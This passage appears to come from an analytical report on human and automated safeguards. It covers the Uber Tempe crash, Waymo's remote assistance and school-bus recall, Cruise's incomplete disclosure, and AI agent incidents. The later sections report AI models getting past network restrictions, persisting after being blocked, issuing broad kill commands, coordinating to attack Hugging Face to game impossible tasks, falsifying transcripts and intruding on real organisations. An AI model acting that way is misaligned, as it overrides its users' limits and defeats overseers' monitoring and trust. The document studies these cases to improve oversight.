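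Controlled tests provide better evidence. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes 13 evaluations in which OpenAI researchers tested whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. In nearly all settings, this worked substantially better than looking only at the model's actions. The researchers scored each monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it did not flag.

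A monitor can score high on that measure and still raise many false alarms. A monitor that catches 95 percent of bad replies and clears 99 percent of good ones scores 0.94. If one reply in 10,000 is bad, about 99 percent of the replies it flags will be harmless. A company could send them all to a second, slower check, but blocking them automatically would annoy about a hundred users for every bad reply it stopped.

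Official guidance is also at an early stage. The US standards agency, NIST, held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after release. Its report (NIST, 2026) records repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring.

A company can test its own monitor without waiting for that guidance. It can mix replies it knows are bad into the stream the monitor reads, without showing them to users, and count how many the monitor catches. If it plants 100 and the monitor flags 60, the company knows that the monitor misses a lot, at least among the kinds of failure it thought to plant.

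## People as a safeguard: safety drivers, remote operators and approval prompts

Companies that don't trust a model to act alone usually add a person who can step in. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test car, a remote operator responds to a robotaxi's requests for help, and a programmer approves an AI agent's commands before they run. Safety arguments often depend on this person. For example, Borg and colleagues rated a failure to detect a pedestrian as controllable because the driver could still brake.

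To brake in time, a safety driver has to be paying attention and have enough information, such as a clear view of a pedestrian or a warning from the car. She needs enough time to react and for the car to stop. She needs authority, meaning that the brake pedal works whatever the car's software is doing. She also needs the skill to brake hard at once, which she may lose if the car does most of the driving. Having one of these rarely makes up for lacking another, since even a very skilled driver can't help while she is looking at her phone.

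### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

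| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
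| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around; the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. To predict an object's path, it compared the object's current position with earlier ones. Whenever the object's classification changed, the software discarded those earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying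 her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The software declared an emergency when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second, and the operator got no alert until the delay ended. The software would then brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it slowed the car gently, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

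This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She had been streaming a television show on her phone for the entire trip, and for about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

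Uber had made its operator less likely to watch the road. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars, and installed a tablet that made recording easier. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her who might have noticed the phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

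Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Each operator was filmed, and although managers rarely checked the video, they caught 18 people breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and fired the other nine. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division or formal safety plan. It trained operators to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but didn't design the software to predict that.

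The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The contributing factors are probably more useful to a company designing a safeguard, because a replacement operator would still have been alone in the car, with nobody watching the camera footage.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash with a dummy and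 also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed substantially. Uber had fixed both problems by the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash.

### Automation complacency

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to watch it less closely than they should, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had supervised a car on it 73 times, so she had probably learned that she could look away without anything happening.

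A human operator becomes a weaker safeguard as the product improves. Suppose a driving system fails once every 100 miles and its operator misses 1 percent of the failures. Over 100,000 miles, she misses ten of 1,000 failures. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails only once every 10,000 miles, but she now misses 20 percent of the failures, or two out of ten over the same distance. The system fails a hundredth as often, but the number of missed failures has fallen only fivefold. A company that assumed she would still miss 1 percent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 20.

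The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. She was also deliberately breaking the rules, and had started the show about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Accident reports can't show how common such behaviour is, because investigators study only trips that ended in accidents. The experiments are better evidence on this point, since researchers can vary how often a system fails and count the failures people miss.

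About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator did respond to a specific alert. It signalled that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A three-second response to a collision alert would have been too slow to save Herzberg, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A company that relies on alerts has to show that its software detects trouble early enough for someone to act.

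### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Most driverless services don't have anyone continuously watching each car remotely. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven, including Aurora (2026), described broadly similar arrangements in which the vehicle sends a request, a person gives advice, and the vehicle's software decides whether it can safely follow it.

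Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that reaches roadworks with an unusual pattern of cones. The car can send a human agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras, and can see a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent then answers the question or, in harder cases, proposes a path. Meanwhile, the car continues to act on its own sensors, and it may reject the answer. In another of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

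Remote agents who respond to cars' requests for help don't have to spend hours watching for a rare failure, which should reduce complacency. But the car has to detect that it needs help. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg without treating this as a reason to slow down, so a remote agent would not have been alerted until far too late.

Remote advice is also too slow to prevent most collisions. In its letter, Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and says a complete exchange takes seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels about 5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 60 metres in three seconds, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car.

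How well the car can check a remote operator's advice depends on the question. It can detect a cyclist in a proposed path, but when it needs the operator to interpret a scene, it may have no good way to detect a wrong answer, as happened when an operator misinformed a car about a school bus. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that such assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", although they don't fully control the car. For safety purposes, this seems right whenever the car acts on a human judgement it can't check.

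Tesla gives its remote operators more authority. As a last resort, they can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. The low speed limit reduces the harm a delay or mistake can do, but it doesn't rule out crashes. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of Tesla's crash filings with the US road safety regulator concerned a collision involving a remote operator.

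People outside the company may need authority too. When a Waymo car was in the way at the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into it after about 30 seconds, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). He then took nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and move the car while in contact with Waymo.

### When every car asks at once

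As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars per agent. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company was expanding to 15 US cities by August, so the ratio may have changed since February. One agent can serve many cars as long as the cars need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

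This can happen when cars share a queue and send requests faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per answer, so together they can answer 210 requests a minute. If 840 cars each need an answer after every two minutes of driving, they would send 420 requests a minute. The queue would grow until each car spent about two minutes waiting for every two minutes it drove.

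Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the area affected by the blackout and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, and over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Hiring more agents would also have helped, but few companies would pay for enough staff to handle the worst evening of the year.

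It is hard to judge how well remote agents perform in ordinary conditions. None of the seven letters gives the share of wrong answers, and Waymo and May Mobility treat their request rates as trade secrets. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. That suggests its cars got better at avoiding obstacles, but the total number of requests may not have fallen. An outside auditor found that Waymo's programme followed the industry's recommended practice, but this is evidence more about training and procedures than about the accuracy of agents' answers.

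The companies also manage fatigue differently. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the extra breaks make the answers more accurate.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

A programmer who uses an AI agent to fix software may see a similar request. The agent proposes a command that would delete files, and the program pauses until the programmer allows or refuses it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined how common such safeguards are by comparing 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with 59 academic papers.

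| Safeguard | How it works | Systems that have it, of 21 | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | The user limits the agent to certain folders, tools or networks | 16 | 4 |
| Approval at run time | The user allows or refuses individual actions | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | The user writes rules for the agent | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labelling | The user marks which data the agent may rely on | 0 | 8 |
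| Intent anchoring | A second model judges whether each action fits the user's request | 0 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues argue that companies settled on human control because they learned from experience that it works better than automatic judgement. One possible reason they give is that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and no model can recover a preference that the user never expressed. Another is that a model that checks another model may be misled by the same hidden instructions. By contrast, a rule that lets the agent read only one folder is easy to enforce and makes the user's meaning clear.

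These reasons are fairly persuasive, but the adoption figures are weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues suggest. They call the 21 systems a natural experiment, yet they didn't compare how often systems with different safeguards caused harm. Companies may have chosen approval prompts because they are cheap to build, because competitors have them, or because they make the user responsible for mistakes. The academic methods are also recent, so companies may not have had time to adopt them. The study relied on public documents, so it could have missed automatic checks that companies keep private.

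The division between human and automatic safeguards is also less clear than the table implies, because users often write their policies in ordinary language that the agent's own model has to interpret and obey. Wang and colleagues, who distrust such models as judges, point out that hidden instructions can defeat a policy like this by manipulating the model.

Their claim that researchers neglect what industry uses also needs qualifying. They count 22 papers on the three safeguards in use and 13 on the two unused ones. Policies get plenty of attention. The neglect is clearest for approval prompts and scope settings, which are the two most common safeguards but have only nine papers between them.

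### Approval fatigue

A single task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can produce dozens of approval prompts, and Wang and colleagues expect people to become "OK-button machines". They ran no user studies, and their main evidence is an analogy with ignored security warnings. The research on complacency gives their worry some independent support, because people reviewing approval prompts must also find a rare failure among many harmless events.

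Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user would see a dangerous request about once every 17 working days. Reading every request carefully, at 30 seconds each, would take half an hour a day. A user who carefully reads only one request in ten, chosen more or less at random, and approves the rest unread will approve about nine out of ten dangerous requests.

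An approval prompt has a big advantage over a safety driver because the agent waits for an answer before acting. The user has the time and authority to refuse, so the more likely problem is a lack of attention or information. A prompt may show the exact command without showing that the folder it deletes contains the only copy of something. A user without programming experience may not understand the command.

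### Making it easier to step in

A design is safer if a person's failure to act doesn't lead to disaster. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if no one answers a request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Approval prompts are similar because the command doesn't run until someone allows it. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, held back the brakes in an emergency and relied on the operator to use them. The results for Volvo's automatic braking are among the clearest measurements of how much a backup for an inattentive person can achieve.

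After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB considered these changes a start, but its report has no data on whether operators became more attentive.

Software can approve an AI agent's harmless actions automatically, so that the user has to review only the risky ones. Wang and colleagues cite an experimental system called RTBAS that prevented all the targeted attacks in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2 percent. None of the 21 systems uses it. The result is promising, but attackers who adapt to a defence often do much better than those in its original tests, as researchers found when they broke 12 published defences for language models.

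Another experimental system, AutoPermissions, predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy, or about nine wrong predictions a day at 60 requests a day. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the users approved requests. If they approved 90 percent of them, a program that always predicted approval would be right 90 percent of the time. If the users were tired when they decided, the program may also have learned their careless approvals.

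An agent can also ask questions before it starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, letting agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74 percent. The experiment measured task completion, not harm, but an agent that knows which database is live seems less likely to delete it by mistake.

Scope settings need attention only when someone sets or changes them. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent too much access. Read-only access would have blocked it whether or not anyone was watching. But permissions tend to widen with use, since a user who is tired of prompts can click "always allow", and only two of the 21 systems offered any way to narrow them again.

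## Investigating, repairing and reporting failures

Some failures get past every safeguard, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database. The company then has to detect the failure, contain the damage, find and fix the causes, check that the fixes work, and report what happened.

When an AI agent deletes a database, the loss is easy to notice. Engineers should cut off the agent's access and restore a backup before they know the cause, because the agent could delete something else while they investigate. They also need to save the agent's logs, prompt and settings, and record the exact version of the model. If the supplier updates the model before they do this, the company may never be able to reproduce the failure.

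When an agent damages live data, the failure usually has several causes. The agent issued a destructive command, its access settings let the command through, and the tests before release never covered that situation. Engineers can change the settings in minutes and check directly whether the agent is locked out, while retraining the model takes longer and can disrupt its other behaviour.

To check the repair, engineers should first reproduce the failure with the old version, then try the same task with the new one. Failures that happen only sometimes need many attempts, and the 3/p rule for first releases applies here too. If the agent used to delete the database in one attempt out of ten, engineers would need about 30 attempts in a row without a deletion to be confident that the failure has become rarer.

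The company also has to tell other people about the failure. Customers who lost data may need to protect themselves, a regulator may know of similar failures elsewhere, and another company may be using the same model with the same settings. The steps don't always happen in order, because if a repair fails, engineers have to look for another cause. This happened to Waymo when its driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses.

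### Waymo and the school buses

School buses in Austin, Texas, flash red lights and extend a stop sign while students get on or off, and state law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. Cameras on the buses filmed Waymo cars breaking this rule 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The city's school district, Austin ISD, described one of the worst cases in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). A car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

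Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other vehicles with priority. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The rule against blocking buses makes sense for city buses and had not caused this problem before the release, but it is dangerous when a school bus has its stop arm out.

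| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring finds what turns out to be the first known case |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such cases and identify the cause; NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
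| 20 November | The school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more buses in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo detected the problem fairly quickly, and its engineers found a specific cause within weeks. It was less effective at containing the problem, because eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout of the fix, and cars with the fault kept driving near schools. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests milder measures, such as putting safety drivers in the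 cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Installing a fix in stages is normally good practice, but Waymo could have kept cars without the fix away from school buses.

The district complained in its letter that five of the 19 violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place, and concluded that the updates weren't working. But Waymo didn't finish the rollout until 17 November, and all 19 violations had happened by 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The five violations are better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early than that the fix failed.

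On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times, fixed the software and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo later filed a recall, but it owned all the vehicles and had finished updating them three weeks earlier. No car had to go to a workshop, and the recall mainly put the fault and the repair on public record.

Waymo believed that the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but it had little time to check before its safety board decided on the recall on 2 December. The rollout had ended 15 days earlier, and those days included Thanksgiving. In Austin the cars had been averaging 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, two school weeks without a violation would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time, so they would have been reasonable evidence of some improvement. Waymo would have needed about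 20 school weeks without a violation to show that the rate had fallen by 90 percent. It also had simulations and data from other cities, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reported that the next violation in Austin came on 1 December.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo later told reporters it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin count is consistent with an improvement but doesn't establish one. The Autopian's *Waymo robotaxis are still not stopping for school buses* put the total at 24 before the January cases, which means five more violations in roughly five school weeks. At the old rate, there would have been seven or eight violations on average over that period, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer.

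### Why the repair was incomplete

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

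The November fix may have worked as intended that morning. It was meant to stop cars from driving on because they seemed to be blocking a bus, and this car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's fix did not prevent a car from driving on after such an answer.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the investigators did. The NTSB calls its account preliminary and, as of September 2026, had not determined a probable cause. Blaming the agent would also leave unexplained why the car needed an agent's help with a bus whose lights were flashing in clear daylight, and why one wrong answer was enough for it to pass the bus. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

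The software may also have trouble recognising the buses' signals. Waymo and the school district have been running joint tests on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that the rule about blocking buses was not the only problem. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release that Waymo blamed, the release can't have caused them.

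A company could avoid this kind of gap by basing the requirement on the hazard rather than on the fault it has just found. Here, the requirement would be that the car must never pass a school bus while the arm is out, whatever the reason. Engineers would then have to consider the remote agent as well as the software. They might require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus, or make the car wait until its own cameras show the arm folding back. Cars would sometimes wait longer than necessary, for example behind a parked bus with a broken arm, but that seems a minor drawback.

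NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was fully installed. This shows that the problem continued, but not how much the fix helped. Suppose there were 25 incidents in the two months before the rollout ended and 30 in the ten months after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

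Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That would be encouraging in Austin, where cameras on the buses catch violations automatically. It means less in places where a violation is caught only if someone happens to see the car, as Koopman says is the case in Atlanta.

### Cruise, October 2023

Waymo was slow to contain its problem, but it described the fault in detail. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, got into far more trouble for leaving out information.

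On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car and had lost track of the woman. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a minor collision, which is safe if nobody is under the car. Because the software had misclassified the first part of the accident, this safety response caused the second part. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one.

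When Cruise staff met regulators and city officials the day after the accident, the company already knew about the dragging. Staff played a video of it over a poor internet connection but didn't mention the dragging aloud. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate wrote that they had intended the video to show the dragging without describing it themselves. The firm found poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had intended to deceive them. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA. It had told journalists about the human driver's part in the accident but not about what its own car did afterwards.

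California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over the false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

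The fines were tiny for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars, so losing the permits and the regulators' trust must have mattered much more. The incomplete disclosure was only one reason for what followed. California's regulator also judged the cars unsafe, and General Motors cited the cost of the business and growing competition. But a full account on the first day would have done Cruise very little harm compared with what it lost, and the regulators were going to see the video eventually.

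### OpenAI's long-running model

Investigating an AI agent is harder in one respect, because a single session can contain days of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company dealt with failures by an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to the model and was monitoring its use. In one case, staff had told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed those instructions and got past restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network. Earlier models had stopped trying when they met the same restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method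 and used it in several record-breaking entries.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and kept trying after an automatic check blocked it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that checks one action at a time would probably approve most of them and miss the overall attempt.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures, which its evaluations had missed. It also found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions in long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. A new monitor now tracks each session as a whole and can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

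Tests built from incidents avoid several faults that OpenAI had found in academic benchmarks years earlier. They use real requests and sessions as long as those in actual use, and the failures they test for are known to happen. OpenAI reports that when the model did better on these tests, it also behaved more safely in live use, a link that can't be shown for many benchmarks. However, the tests cover only failures that have already happened, and a model may learn to avoid the particular mistakes in them without becoming safer in general. A team can reduce this second problem by varying the details and keeping some variations out of training.

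To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't give the numbers, and the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

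The label "low severity" also deserves scrutiny. In one of these cases, the model gave a command that would have stopped every program it was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out and nothing happened, but a safety engineer would usually score the failure by what it could plausibly have done. In another case, the model looked for machines belonging to other employees and tried to connect to them without a good reason.

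OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The pause worked because few people were using the model and OpenAI was watching, and neither condition would last long after a public release.

### Intrusions during security tests

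The day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed a much larger failure. During a test of hacking skills, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI.

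METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sent two of its staff and an outside researcher to OpenAI for six days to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The trouble often began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and shared what they learned. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

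The repair depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could protect the answers better. If they were trying to pass automated scoring on tasks that nobody could complete, OpenAI should also find and remove those tasks.

METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's plans for repair, the earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators read about 1,300 very long transcripts with the help of AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR also admits that it had an interest in not discouraging companies from inviting investigators again, whereas the NTSB doesn't depend on invitations. The report is good evidence of what the agents under investigation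 did, but not of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these cases, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Detection took between three and seven months because nobody had been watching closely enough at the time.

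The direct cause was a setup mistake that left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. In July, Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless in pursuing their task. It also regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

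Anthropic reached this view partly by experiment. It restarted the models from points in the original sessions and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Such experiments test an explanation better than reading the model's reasons does, and investigators of a car crash or a human error can rarely do anything like them. Anthropic still couldn't find a single root cause in the model's training.

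Repairs change both the model and the environment it runs in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation. They must also confirm that every task can be solved, which addresses the same trigger METR found at OpenAI. They must phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

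Anthropic is more confident in the safeguards around its models than in the models themselves. In a simulated version of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the situation was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the recorded incidents, but a separate monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst one. For now, a sealed environment that someone has checked is probably a better safeguard than the model's judgement.

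### Who has to be told

These companies chose to publish much of what is known about their agents. Reporting duties are meant to make the public record rely less on voluntary disclosure. The main schemes differ in who must report, what they must report and how quickly.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, often from news stories | Harms and near harms involving AI | None | Voluntary |
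| NHTSA's crash reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes above certain thresholds | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones | Issued in 2021, relaxed in June 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread harms | Originally due in August 2026; the EU has moved to delay the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
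| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force since January 2026 |

Whether a company must report a failure depends on how the reporting rule defines an incident. NHTSA's order covers crashes, so it didn't require Waymo to report the 19 cars in the Austin school bus case, none of which crashed. The order does cover the crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. A regulator that relied on crash reports alone would miss the school bus incidents, which give an earlier warning of a fault that could kill a child.

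California's law has a similar gap for AI agents. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Anthropic's four intrusions may well fall outside this definition, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting it, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, but lawyers could still dispute whether this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

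The delay to Europe's high-risk rules mostly affects products such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents there since August 2025.

### What incident counts can show

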